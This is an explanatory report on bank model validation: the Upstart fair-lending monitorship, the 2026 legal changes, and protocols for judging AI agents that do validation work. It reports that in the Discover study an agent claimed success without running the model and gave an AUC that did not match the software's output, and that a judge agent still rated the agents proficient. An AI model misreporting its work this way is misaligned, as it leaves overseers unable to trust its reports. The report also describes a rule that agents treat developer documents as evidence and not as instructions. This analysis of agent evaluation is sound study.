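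In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Jack Lindsey (2026) reports that Anthropic's interpretability team has given up a complete explanation of neural networks as its main goal, because that has proved so difficult, and now favours safety work that could be useful within 18 months. Turning internal activity into text is one of the more promising areas. Anthropic already uses monitors based on it in production, though Lindsey says the tools are not reliable enough to be the main safeguard. A bank that rents a model from an outside company usually has no access to its internal activity, so for now its validators will mostly have to change the inputs and see what happens to the answers.

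## The Upstart dispute over choosing a fairer lending model

FinRegLab's tests showed that automated searches can find credit models that are fairer but slightly less accurate. A lender then has to decide whether to use one. The most detailed public record of that decision concerns Upstart, a US company whose software assesses and prices consumer loans for banks and investors. An independent monitor tested Upstart's model and found a fairer version that it considered usable, but the monitor and Upstart never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up.

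### Who agreed to the review, and why

Upstart's model uses applicants' education as well as their credit histories. In February 2020 an advocacy group, the Student Borrower Protection Center, reported that graduates of colleges serving mainly Black or Hispanic students paid more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. Five senators wrote to the company, and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, also raised concerns. Upstart stopped grouping colleges by their students' admission test scores and made other changes, but denied any wrongdoing.

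Under the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020) with Upstart and the Center, Upstart would pay up to $1.75 million for a neutral monitor and adopt the monitor's recommendations within a commercially reasonable time. The two groups promised not to sue over lending discrimination while the agreement lasted. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could end the agreement and sue over the lending, but they could not ask a court to enforce the agreement. The monitor was to look for fairer models that "maintain the Model's predictiveness", but the parties did not define that phrase.

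Relman Colfax, the civil rights law firm that took the job, described its methods in *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2021). It reused the title for its 2022 report on the results and its final report in March 2024. Consultants in machine learning and statistics did much of the technical work.

### What the monitor tested and found

The monitor followed the three-step legal test for disparate impact, which is disproportionate harm to a protected group, whether or not anyone intended it. The first step is to determine whether the model disadvantages a protected group, and the second is to determine whether it serves a legitimate business need. If it does both, the third step is to determine whether a less discriminatory alternative would still serve that need.

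Like the FinRegLab researchers, the monitor had to estimate applicants' race. If the estimate gave someone an even chance of being Black or White, that person counted as half a case in each group. The monitor looked for alternatives if a group's adverse impact ratio, which compares approval rates, was below 0.90 and the gap was unlikely to be due to chance. For interest rates, the threshold was a standardised difference of more than 0.30.

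In both 2021 and early 2022, only Black applicants' approval rates crossed these thresholds. Relman Colfax did not publish the ratios, because the agreement kept specific test results confidential. It found no evidence that any single input acted as a stand-in for race, but its method could not detect stand-ins that the model created by combining inputs.

Software then tried many combinations of inputs and settings. The monitor would reject an alternative that created a new disparity for another group, significantly worsened an existing one, or failed the usual validation checks. It also would not recommend a model that performed "meaningfully worse" than the existing model. Upstart measured performance by an error score that combined mistakes about default with mistakes about early repayment.

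The monitor focused on two candidates, which it called Model 2 and Model 4.

| Compared with the existing model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Better | Better still, at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |
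| Prediction of default alone | About the same | Worse, especially for riskier borrowers |

The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but Upstart had updated its model before the analysis was complete. So the monitor recommended a procedure for future updates instead. Upstart adopted most of it, but not the rule on how much accuracy an alternative could lose.

### Two ways to judge a loss of accuracy

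The monitor began with the uncertainty in the existing model's score. Upstart had divided its loan data into five parts, trained the model on four and tested it on the fifth, and repeated this until it had tested the model on every part. The monitor calculated that the average of the five scores had a standard error of 10 points, so it treated any alternative within 10 points of the existing model as good enough. It reasoned that Upstart had chosen to use a model that might perform 10 points worse than expected, so Upstart could not reasonably call that performance unacceptable.

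Upstart tested the two models on the same loans, calculated the difference between their results each time, and checked whether the average difference was larger than chance would explain.

These methods can lead to opposite conclusions. Suppose the existing model's error scores on five sets of loans are 480, 490, 500, 510 and 520, and an alternative scores exactly 5 points worse on each set. The existing model's average is 500 with a standard error of about 7, so the alternative's average of 505 passes the monitor's test. But the alternative scored worse on every set, so under Upstart's method it is without doubt less accurate.

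Upstart's method is the better way to measure the difference. Some sets of loans are harder to predict than others, which affects both models, and comparing them on the same loans removes most of that variation. The monitor's interval also depends on how much data the lender has. With twenty sets of loans and the same spread of scores, the standard error would fall to about 3.5 points and the same alternative would fail, although it would be no worse than before. This nearly happened with Upstart. Relman Colfax calculated that using 15 test results instead of five would reduce the interval to about 5 points, which Model 2 would pass by only 0.2. (It considered 5 points too narrow, because the 15 results were not independent.)

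However, Upstart's test doesn't show whether the difference mattered, which was the monitor's question, because with enough loans even a tiny loss of accuracy will be statistically significant. Relman Colfax warned that a lender that insists on equal performance will rarely if ever adopt a fairer model, because developers have already tuned the existing one to do well on the chosen score. The lender's tests would then risk becoming "window-dressing".

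The evidence was mixed on whether the loss in performance mattered. The monitor trained simplified versions of an existing model and an alternative on loans made before December 2018. The alternative was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019, and it outperformed the existing model on two of the five sets of newer loans. This suggests that small losses in testing may disappear in use. But the monitor had used later loans to decide which inputs to drop, which may have helped the alternative, and the newer loans it tested came from only one quarter.

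By Upstart's own standard, however, a loss of 4.8 points is substantial. The company normally updated its model only if the new version improved the error score by at least one point, which it considered enough to justify the cost. Upstart also argued that it depends more on accuracy than an ordinary bank does, because investors can take their money elsewhere if its predictions disappoint them.

The profit figures also seem to support Upstart, but the monitor calculated them by assuming that the existing model's predictions were correct. That assumption tends to make any model that disagrees with the existing one look less profitable. The calculation also leaves out profits from people the existing model would wrongly reject.

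A better rule would combine the two approaches. The parties could first agree on the largest loss of performance worth accepting, then compare the models on the same loans and adopt the alternative if its loss was reliably smaller. The makers of Fibresolve similarly checked that their updated software was not worse by more than a fixed margin. But someone still has to choose the margin. Some lenders allow a 5% drop in a standard accuracy measure because they would not rebuild a model for a drop of that size. The same principle could justify a limit for Upstart of 10 points, based on the uncertainty it tolerates, or one point, based on the improvements it pursues.

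### Who has to prove what

In court, the lender has to show that its model serves a legitimate need, and the challenger then has to show that a less discriminatory alternative would serve it too. The monitor assumed that Upstart could show a legitimate need. It also presumed that an alternative inside the interval was good enough, so in practice Upstart had to explain why the loss mattered. Upstart's approach put the burden on anyone who wanted to replace the existing model.

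The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose both sides accept a loss of up to 6 points, and the measured loss is 5 with a plausible range of 2 to 8. Neither the challenger can show that the loss is below 6 nor the lender that it is above 6, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses the dispute. More data might settle the question, but borrowers take years to repay or default.

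The law did not specify how close the alternative had to be. Under the official commentary on the lending rules then in force, the test was whether the need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by less harmful means. Some courts required an "equally effective" alternative, though at least one said that this did not mean identical. The federal housing department had rejected the "equally effective" wording in 2013 and required only that the alternative serve the lender's interest. Relman Colfax knew of no case directly like Upstart's and accepted that a court might agree with the company.

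### Three models and two reasonable rules

The following example is invented. A lender's software has found two alternatives to its current model, and all three models approve 60% of majority applicants. AUC is the accuracy measure from the FinRegLab study, and a higher score is better.

| Model | AUC | Minority approval rate | Approval ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| A (current) | 0.870 | 45% | 0.75 |
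| B | 0.865 | 51% | 0.85 |
| C | 0.850 | 57% | 0.95 |

One rule is to choose the fairest model that loses no more than 0.010 of AUC, which selects B because C loses 0.020. Another is to choose the most accurate model with an approval ratio of at least 0.90, which selects C because A and B are below 0.90.

Both rules are easy to defend. The first limits the cost to investors and the number of loans to people who can't repay them. The second keeps the lender from stopping while a large gap remains. A lender that accepts no measurable loss would keep A.

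Test results can rule some models out. If the software also found a model with an AUC of 0.860 and a ratio of 0.80, nobody who cared only about these two measures would choose it, because B is better on both. But none of A, B and C beats another on both measures. C approves 60 more of every 1,000 minority applicants than B does, but in about 15 more of every 1,000 pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, it rates the defaulter as the safer borrower. Testing the models again would make those numbers more precise, but it wouldn't show whether the extra approvals justify the extra errors.

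Converting everything into money doesn't remove the choice either. If C approves 60 more borrowers than B but earns $500,000 a year less, each additional approval costs the lender about $8,300. The lender still has to decide whether to pay that, and how to count those of the 60 who will default.

The choice among Upstart's real options also depended on the rule. The monitor's rule selected Model 2. A rule that required a ratio of at least 0.90 for every group would have selected Model 4, and Upstart's rule would presumably have kept the existing model.

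### Can a written threshold settle the argument?

Defenders of automation can reply that a lender needs to make this choice only once, by writing down a threshold. Software can then apply that threshold to every update more consistently than people who argue over each case.

The monitorship provides some support for this. The 2022 results came 21 months after the parties signed the agreement, by which time Upstart had replaced the model under review. Safeguards for confidential data caused some of the delay, but a lender that frequently updates its model can't hold a long debate each time. A fixed threshold also makes it harder for a lender to find a new excuse for rejecting each alternative. The monitor wanted Upstart to follow a repeatable procedure at every update, and many of its other rules are easy to program. Even when two alternatives help different groups, software can count how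 many more people in each group would have been approved at the comparison group's rate, add the counts, and choose the model that reduces the total most.

Upstart and the monitor disagreed about which threshold to use, not how to apply it, and they still had not agreed 18 months after the 2022 report. Both proposals were already precise enough to program, and programming either one would have given one side what it wanted. Applying a rule consistently also helps little if the rule almost never selects a fairer model. Upstart said its approach could still reduce disparities substantially, but the monitor did not verify this.

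A written threshold also leaves a lot of discretion elsewhere. Upstart accepted 0.90 as the ratio below which it would look for alternatives. Citing operating costs, it planned to use its newest search method to reduce disparities only if the ratio was below 0.80 or the model also overpredicted default for the group concerned. Otherwise, between 0.80 and 0.90, it would use an older method. Two lenders with the same official threshold could therefore differ greatly in how thoroughly they search. The choice of accuracy measure also matters, since Model 2 was worse on Upstart's combined score but about as good at predicting default.

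Software could have narrowed the disagreement. The parties could have run both rules on Upstart's past updates and counted how often each would have selected a fairer model, how many more Black applicants it would have approved, and how those models performed on later loans. The results would have tested the monitor's fear that Upstart's rule would have little effect and Upstart's fear that the monitor's rule would be expensive, but they would not have shown how much profit to give up for each additional approval. The defenders are therefore right that software can take over the routine decisions once people have chosen a threshold, but people with different interests still have to settle what that threshold should be.

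### The law after 2025 and 2026

The legal reason for the threshold has since changed. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act prohibits discrimination in all kinds of lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) writes the main rules under it, Regulation B. In 2020 the CFPB expected Upstart to test its model for adverse impact and research less discriminatory alternatives.

In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to "deprioritize enforcement" of disparate-impact rules (ABA Banking Journal, *Consumer groups, vendors sue CFPB over changes to fair lending enforcement*, 2026). By spring 2026 the CFPB had stopped using disparate impact in supervision and enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). On April 22, 2026 it issued a final rule that removed the disparate-impact test from Regulation B. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* summary states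 that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act "does not recognize disparate-impact liability".

The new rule took effect on July 21, 2026 and remains in force while two lawsuits proceed. Mondaq's *Lawsuit Challenging CFPB’s Revised ECOA Rule Moves Forward* reports that the plaintiffs in the first, filed in Washington in May, did not ask the court to suspend the rule in the meantime. Written arguments will continue until January 12, 2027, and the losing side will probably appeal. The plaintiffs include BLDS, whose statistician worked for the Upstart monitor, and SolasAI, which took part in the FinRegLab study. Both sell fair-lending analysis, so they have both expertise and a commercial interest in the old test. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) reports that the NAACP Legal Defense Fund represents plaintiffs in the second case, filed in Massachusetts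 in October.

The CFPB's rule does not change the Fair Housing Act, which covers mortgages and other home loans. The Supreme Court held in 2015 that people can bring disparate-impact claims under that Act. State laws may also matter, and the monitor did not assess Upstart's inputs under them.

Suppose a lender programmed its software in 2022 to search for alternative models whenever a ratio fell below 0.90, and to install the fairest one within 10 error points. The software would have chosen the same model on July 20, 2026 as on July 22. But federal regulations no longer support the reason for the search on ordinary personal loans, though the Fair Housing Act still supports it on mortgages. The lender could keep the threshold for all loans, keep it only for home loans, or delete it. If a court then overturns the rule, a lender that deleted the threshold may need to restore it.

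Keeping it could also carry a legal risk. Under the new commentary, quoted in Mondaq's *Advocacy Groups And Private Companies File Lawsuit Against Revised ECOA Rule*, neutral criteria may still be illegal if they act as proxies for a characteristic such as race and the lender intended them to advantage or disadvantage people on that basis. Someone might argue that a lender intends this when it selects inputs because they raise Black applicants' approval rate. The lender could answer that it scores everyone by the same formula and that none of the inputs is a proxy. It's unclear how a court would rule.

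Monitoring software would not detect any of this from the loan data, since neither the applicants nor the model's errors changed when the rule took effect. The lender can prepare for such changes by recording which law or policy each threshold serves and who has the authority to change it. A lawyer who reads about a new rule can then find the thresholds it affects, and the lender can decide what to do with them before the next model update.

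## AI agents doing the work of bank model validators

Validators spend most of their time reading developers' documentation, rerunning models, looking for weak points and writing up what they find, and little on thresholds like those in the Upstart dispute. AI agents can now attempt all four of those main tasks. The April 2026 US guidance excludes generative and agentic AI, so banks must decide for themselves how to control such agents. They also face the difficult task of determining whether an agent finds anything that ordinary software would have missed.

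### The crew at Discover

In *Agentic AI Systems Applied to Tasks in Financial Services*, Okpala, Golgoon and Kannan (2025) describe two teams of agents, or "crews", that they built at the US card company Discover. One crew builds a model and the other validates it. A person chooses which agent runs next, gives it instructions and can send its work back.

The validation crew has these agents, plus one that writes the final report:

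| Agent | Job | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation | Compares the developers' documentation with a modelling guide | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Replication | Rebuilds the model with the same settings and compares the scores | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Conceptual soundness | Examines the model's assumptions and which inputs matter most | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
| Outcomes | Tests the model on distorted data | GPT-3.5 Turbo |
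| Judge | Reviews the other agents' work and advises the person in charge | DeepSeek-R1 |

Okpala and colleagues tested the crews on three public datasets: 284,807 card transactions, a set of credit card applications, and 32,581 loans. They used no Discover customer data.

The loan results are reported in the most detail. The first crew built an XGBoost model that classified 93.4% of the test loans correctly, and the replication agent rebuilt it with almost identical scores. When the outcomes agent shifted the numerical inputs, accuracy fell to 79%, and precision, the share of predicted defaults that were real, fell from 97% to 52%. Accuracy barely changed when the agent added extreme values instead.

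On the card transactions, the same kind of shift lowered accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.8%, because almost all transactions are legitimate. But precision fell from 98% to 54%, so nearly half of the fraud alerts would have been false.

Okpala and colleagues take these falls as signs that the models may struggle when conditions change. They may be right, but shifting the inputs at random destroys information, so any model that uses its inputs will get worse. To interpret the result, a validator would need to know whether such a shift could really happen and how large a fall is acceptable, and the crew had no threshold for either.

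### What a validator might have questioned

In the published run on the loans, the conceptual soundness agent ranked the model's inputs by importance. The top four were the loan's size relative to income (30%), the loan's grade (24%), its amount (24%) and its interest rate (9%). The agent concluded that these inputs "align with domain knowledge" and support the model's soundness.

A validator would probably have asked where the grade came from. Lenders usually set a loan's grade and interest rate after assessing the applicant's risk. If that happened here, the model's predictions partly repeated an earlier assessment, and the bank could not use the model on applicants who did not yet have a grade.

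The card application model looks more suspicious. It scored 99.9%, and its two most important inputs were whether the applicant had a work phone and a mobile phone. When a credit model is almost perfect, the usual explanations are that the answer has leaked into the inputs or that nearly everyone in the data belongs to one class. Okpala and colleagues instead suggest that the model captured the patterns well, and they note that a public solution and an automated modelling tool scored about the same. But if the data contain a leak, it would raise those scores too. Replicating the model would not expose the fault either, because a copy trained on the same data would reproduce it along with the score.

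The people in the study did catch some faults of this kind. They rejected the most popular public solution to the fraud problem because its author had rebalanced the data before setting aside the test cases, which let information leak between the training and test data. They rejected another because its data listed some applicants as 1,000 years old. They also made a mistake that software could have caught. Their description of the loan data implies that 78% of the loans defaulted, but the published accuracy, precision and recall (the share of defaults the model caught) are only possible if about 22% did.

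The agents needed help with simpler things too. The replication agent's code crashed until the person in charge told it which software library to load. The outcomes agent created the distorted data but reported success without running the model on them, and the person had to point this out. Its final answer then gave an AUC of 0.823 for the shifted data, although the test software had returned 0.766. The mismatch may be an error in the published log. In the published part of its report, the judge agent does not mention it and rates the agents as proficient.

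Okpala and colleagues checked the outputs by hand and found them accurate, but they did not plant faults for the crew to find or compare the crew with human validators. The modelling guide was AI-generated, for illustration. The study therefore shows that agents could, with help, carry out the steps of a validation in 2025, but not how many faults they would catch. GPT-3.5 Turbo is now very old, and current models would make far fewer coding mistakes.

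### Using human ratings to calibrate automated scores

The judge in Discover's crew is another language model, and the study did not measure how often its verdicts matched a person's. *Human-Calibrated Automated Testing and Validation of Generative Language Models* (Sudjianto, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) starts from human ratings instead. Its method is for assistants that answer questions from a fixed collection of documents, such as a bank's product terms.

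Software first groups the documents by topic and samples from every group, so that rare topics get tested too. A language model writes questions about the sampled documents, and the assistant answers them. Software then scores the answers in several ways, including how closely the meaning of each sentence matches a passage in the documents. Similarity can mislead because "the fee applies" closely resembles "the fee does not apply", so another score comes from a model trained to recognise whether one text follows from another or contradicts it.

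None of these scores has a natural pass mark, so people rate a sample of the answers. A logistic regression uses their ratings to convert each score into the probability that a person would accept the answer.

A technique called conformal prediction then uses a second rated sample to help determine which cases are clear enough for software to decide. For each answer in the sample, the software subtracts the probability it gave to the person's verdict from 1. If the bank wants 90% confidence, the software finds the value that about 90% of these results do not exceed.

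If that value is 0.7, the software keeps every verdict with a probability of at least 0.3. When an answer has a 90% chance of acceptance, the software keeps "accept" and drops "reject", which has a 10% chance, so it can decide. When the chance is 50%, it keeps both verdicts, and a person should look at the answer.

About 90% of the time, the remaining verdicts will include the one a person would have given, as long as the new answers resemble the rated ones. A bank that adds a new product to its documents would therefore need new ratings. The 90% is an average, so the figure could be 97% for questions about cards and 70% for questions about mortgages. If the raters share a misunderstanding, the calibrated software will repeat it.

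Sudjianto and colleagues break the scores down by topic and type of question to find where an assistant is weak. They might find, for example, that it does badly on mortgage questions that require combining several documents. The scores measure the weakness, but someone still has to work out its cause. The paper illustrates the method with examples but does not report how much human reading it saves.

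### Separating the agent's work from the tests

A bank also needs to know what an agent adds to a validation, and a before-and-after comparison can be very misleading. Suppose a bank puts its model records in order, writes a set of automatic tests and gives its validators an agent, all in the same year. The validators then work faster and find more faults. The agent seems to be a success, but the better records and new tests may account for all of the improvement.

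In November 2026, Ahmadi Achachlouei (2026), in *Separating Automation Gains from Agent Contributions in AI-Assisted Model Validation*, proposed a protocol that compares three arms:

- P0 is the bank's present practice.
- P1 adds well-kept records, compulsory deterministic tests and a fixed sequence of steps, and leaves approval to people. It uses no language model.
- P2 is P1 plus one agent with one task.

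The difference between P0 and P1 is the gain from better records and tests, and the difference between P1 and P2 is the gain from the agent. P1 and P2 are otherwise identical, and P1 does not change during a round of testing. P1 still works if the agent fails or the bank switches it off.

The agent can only make proposals. It cannot skip a test, decide how serious a finding is or approve a model. It must also treat the developers' documents as evidence and never as instructions, because a language model might obey an instruction in them to skip the section on calibration. Ahmadi Achachlouei has not yet built the software that would enforce these limits.

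### How the protocol scores an agent

Two validators who did not help write the cases score the agent's output before anyone edits it. The agent gets credit for detection only if it finds a fault that P1 has not already reported. It may also explain a reported fault, judge how much it matters or draft the text, but the protocol counts this work only as hours saved.

Some agents would find more faults simply by flagging everything. To discourage this, the cases contain decoys, visible but harmless differences such as two ways of encoding the same value. Calling a decoy a defect counts as a false alarm. The validators also judge whether each extra test, request for evidence or escalation was necessary. Agents can also err in the opposite direction, by believing whatever the developers wrote. An agent that adopts a false claim by the developers anywhere in its output counts as endorsing it,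 even if it questions the claim in another paragraph.

If an agent's output is missing or unusable, the agent is counted as having missed every fault in that case. Suppose two cases each contain one fault that P1 does not report. The agent finds the first but returns a broken file for the second. Its miss rate would be 0% if the researchers scored only the usable file, but under the protocol it is 50%. Medical researchers call this an intention-to-treat analysis, and they use it because patients who drop out of a trial are often those who were doing badly.

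When the agent finds a fault that a deterministic test could have caught, the bank writes that test and adds it to P1 between rounds. Ahmadi Achachlouei calls this fold-back. It prevents a bank from reserving easy work for the agent just to make the agent look useful. The agent can't get detection credit for the same fault again, but it receives a discovery credit for prompting the test.

### Five scripts and no agents

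Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote six versions of an invented credit scorecard, containing five faults. In one version, people who use most of their credit limit get the wrong weight, which P1's tests catch. For someone who uses 90% of the limit, this error lowers the predicted risk of default from about 16% to 7% and raises the score from 536 to 561, above the approval line of 550.

Another version puts people who use exactly 80% of their limit in the wrong band. Their scores rise by 11.5 points but stay below the approval line, so a test that compared only approvals and rejections would miss the fault. P1 compares the scores, so it catches the fault. It also reports a second fault, that the developers' test plan left out this boundary.

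P1 does not report the other two faults. One is a group of borrowers with far more defaults than the model predicted. The other is a lack of evidence, in a study of an input based on the applicant's district, on how that input affects different groups of people. The last two versions of the scorecard have no faults, though one contains several harmless changes.

Ahmadi Achachlouei wrote five scripts with known behavior to take this test. No real agent has taken it. The ideal script gives the correct response to every case. The parrot repeats what P1 reports. The escalator does the same, but also asks for more evidence and escalates every case. The flagger treats harmless differences as defects, and the anchored script accepts the developers' claims.

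| | Ideal | Parrot | Escalator | Flagger | Anchored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cases judged correctly | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Faults found | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| Faults found that P1 did not report | 2 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| False alarms on decoys | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 0 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 of 14 |
| Unnecessary actions | 0 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 0 |
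| False claims endorsed | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

None of the four flawed scripts finds anything new, because P1 had already reported all three of the faults they found. Three of them also create work or repeat errors. The other rows show these problems, but the four scripts tie on the first two, so a bank that read only those might conclude that any of them was a moderately useful assistant.

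Because the same person wrote the cases, the scripts and the marking rules, this tests the scoring. It shows that the protocol can distinguish these behaviours when ordinary scores cannot. Real agents will probably mix several of these behaviours, and two validators will then have to agree on what counts as unnecessary.

### Forty-five defaults where the model expected twenty

In one case, the developers describe the model's calibration as acceptable, but the records show 45 defaults in segment B, where the model predicted 20. If defaults are independent, a number that high would occur by chance only about once in a million times.

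Developers can easily miss a gap like this if they check only the total. Suppose the model also predicted 80 defaults in segment A, and 55 occurred. Its predictions would then add up to 100 defaults, exactly the number that occurred overall.

P1 originally had no test for separate segments, so an agent that noticed the gap would have earned detection credit. After the first round, Ahmadi Achachlouei added a test that compares expected and observed defaults in every segment. This test detects the fault every time, regardless of what the developers wrote.

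The parrot's scores then rise to five of six cases and four of five faults because it has one more P1 finding to repeat, although its script is unchanged. Its score for detection beyond P1 is still zero. The ideal script gets a discovery credit for the segment fault and has only the district study left to detect.

If a real agent had found the gap, its lasting contribution would have been the idea for the test. That idea could be very useful because the bank could run the test on all its models, but the bank would then no longer need the agent to find this kind of fault.

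The new test still doesn't explain why segment B had so many defaults, and the right repair depends on the cause, as in the earlier default-rate example. The protocol measures an agent's help with this question only in hours saved, which seems too narrow. An agent might trace the gap to a faulty data feed when a hurried validator would have recalibrated the model. That would prevent a bad repair even if it saved no time. A bank could measure this by planting faults with known causes and scoring the diagnoses separately.

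### How many hours an agent has to save

The protocol includes a formula for the number of hours an agent must save on each validation to pay for itself:

h* = (C/N + c) / r

C is the fixed cost of introducing the agent, N is the number of validations that will use it, c is the extra running cost of each validation and r is the cost of an hour of staff time. Ahmadi Achachlouei's example has a fixed cost of $100,000, a running cost of $100 and staff time at $150 an hour:

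- 10 validations: (10,000 + 100) / 150 ≈ 67 hours
- 20 validations: (5,000 + 100) / 150 = 34 hours
- 50 validations: (2,000 + 100) / 150 = 14 hours

These are net hours. If the agent saves 30 hours of drafting, but the validator spends 12 hours checking the draft and the developers spend 8 hours answering unnecessary questions, the net saving is 10 hours, which is too little even with 50 validations.

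Large banks can recover the fixed cost more easily because they validate more models. In Deloitte's survey, small banks had an average of 58 models and large banks 365. If two banks with these inventories validated a third of their models in a year and faced the costs in the example, the small bank would need to save about 35 hours per validation to break even and the large one about 6. A large bank would probably pay more to introduce the agent, but not necessarily six times as much.

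The measured saving also has to be reliable, so the agent passes only if the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the average saving is above h*. For example, a bank that plans 20 validations might measure an average saving of 40 hours, with an interval from 28 to 52. The agent would fail because 28 is below the h* of 34. It may well be saving enough, but the bank would need more data to find out.

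### Why twelve clean trials prove little

However much an agent saves, a bank would want to know how often it makes serious errors, such as citing evidence that doesn't support its claim or leaving out an important finding. Ahmadi Achachlouei plans a pilot with 12 independently written families of cases. An agent with a high failure rate could, by luck, make no such error in any of them.

If the agent fails in a share p of cases, the chance of 12 clean trials in a row is (1 − p)¹². With a failure rate of 10%, that chance is 28%, so a clean record would not be surprising. The usual upper limit is the failure rate at which the chance of a clean record drops to 5%:

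(1 − p)¹² = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/12) ≈ 0.22

Twelve clean trials are compatible with a failure rate as high as about 22%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the agent would need 299 clean trials.

The pilot will include two versions of each case, for a total of 24 outputs. An agent that misreads one version will probably misread the other, so Ahmadi Achachlouei counts families rather than treating the outputs as 24 independent trials, which would lower the limit to about 12%. He accepts that the pilot can't establish a 1% failure rate or show that an agent is worth its cost. The pilot is meant to test whether the method is workable. It will fail if, for instance, fewer than 20 of the 24 outputs are complete or the two validators disagree too often.

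Few banks carry out 299 comparable validations in a year, so a bank that wanted this much evidence would have to invent most of the cases. An agent might do better on invented cases than on real submissions, which are longer and messier.

### Can current models interpret results?

The research group Epoch AI has tested recent models on its own staff's work, which includes interpreting data and writing up findings. In October 2026, it gave six models 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% when Epoch graded their work by the standards it applies to people (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

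Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of general ability. Two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and stop after their first attempt, and they had trouble identifying the key findings.

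Picking out the key findings is a large part of a validator's job. An agent might describe forty test results correctly but give the result for segment B the same two sentences as every other result. A reader could then miss the one result that should have kept the model from being used.

However, the best average score rose by 17 points in about a month, if the two rounds are comparable. A typical validator's work may also fall short of Epoch's standard, and Epoch's tasks did not involve bank models. The results are good evidence that current AI models still need an expert reader on this kind of work, but that evidence may soon be out of date.

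Baig, Joren and Benton tested a related kind of judgement with a benchmark called TASTE. Models were given 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and had to pick the one in each pair that experienced researchers preferred. Baig and colleagues estimate that such researchers would get 77% right. The models' scores ranged from 41%, no better than chance, to 60% for Claude Fable 5. Random guessing would score 60% or more about one time in 25, and testing several models makes it more likely that one will do so by luck, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. Validators make a similar judgement when they decide which further test is worth running, although choosing a promising study is different from interpreting a finished one.

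Banks' own accounts add little so far. In *Agentic AI set to drive end-to-end automation of MRM workflows*, Dorothee Ancira of Santander UK says her team is starting to think about where AI could support validators and how to become confident in its outputs. Carlos Diaz mentions faster validations in the same article, but these come from conventional automation, so in the protocol's terms they are a gain of P1 over P0. He expects agents to plan the tests, fetch the components and draft the documents, with a validator approving the plan and the report, but he gives no measured results for agents. Some banks may have better unpublished figures, but these would be hard to interpret unless the bank had also measured what its tests could do without an agent.

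### Shared blind spots

In Discover's experiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote most of the code for building the models and also powered three of the validation agents. DeepSeek-R1 wrote the modelling crew's documentation, checked it against the guide and judged the work of both crews. Banks split these jobs between employees so that no one person builds a model, validates it and then reviews the validation.

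The validating agent may miss the same faults as the building agent. Suppose AI tools leave a serious fault in 10% of the models they build, and the validating agent misses 20% of these faults. If its misses are unrelated to how the faults arose, 2% of models go into use with a serious fault. But if the agent shares the misconceptions that caused the faults, it might miss 80% of them, and 8% of models would go into use with one. Testing the agent on faults planted by people would not reveal the problem, because it might still catch 80% of those.

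Sudjianto and colleagues give this as one reason to avoid using language models as judges, since the judge may share the misconceptions of the model it assesses. Epoch's November test found a related bias, in which the models preferred their own output to better work by people.

Banks could use different models for building and validating. Ancira makes a similar recommendation, that banks should not use exactly the same tools everywhere, just as they would not have the same analyst do both jobs. A second model should help with errors specific to the first, but it may not help with errors that both learned from the same sources. For example, many models were probably trained on the same public solutions to the fraud problem, including the one that leaked information into its test.

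Software engineers have long known about this difficulty. Ahmadi Achachlouei cites a 1986 experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 students at two universities each wrote a program to the same specification. The programs failed on the same inputs more often than they would have if their errors had been independent.

Deterministic tests are a stronger safeguard. A program that compares 45 defaults with 20 gives the same answer regardless of a language model's assessment of the borrowers. But the people or AI tools that write the tests can make mistakes. P1 compares the reference and deployed versions of Ahmadi Achachlouei's scorecard. Both come from the same author and specification, so if the specification is wrong, both can give the same wrong answer.

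Ahmadi Achachlouei is unusually open about the defects in the tests, and reports nine in all. In an early version, the deployed scorecard reused the reference code, so the test compared the code with itself. In a later one, the comparison never ran the deployed scorecard and therefore always passed. Despite these defects, the successive versions passed all of their own checks, which numbered 15, 41 and 62.

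Finding the defects required reviews of the design, most of which Ahmadi Achachlouei led with help from AI. The paper also acknowledges that Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the experimental design and wrote some of the code. This is modest evidence that an AI-assisted reader can find faults that deterministic tests miss. However, the paper doesn't separate the AI's findings from those of a person, so it doesn't show how much the AI added.

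A bank could test whether using a different language model for validation helps. It could collect cases where faults were found after its AI tools had built a model, then give the original submissions to two validating agents, one based on the same language model as the building tools and one based on another company's. If both agents missed the same faults, the second language model would have added little protection. The bank should also give the submissions to human validators who have not seen them before, because human validators make mistakes too and may share the developers' training and assumptions.

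## JPMorgan's 2012 risk model and the reliability of human review

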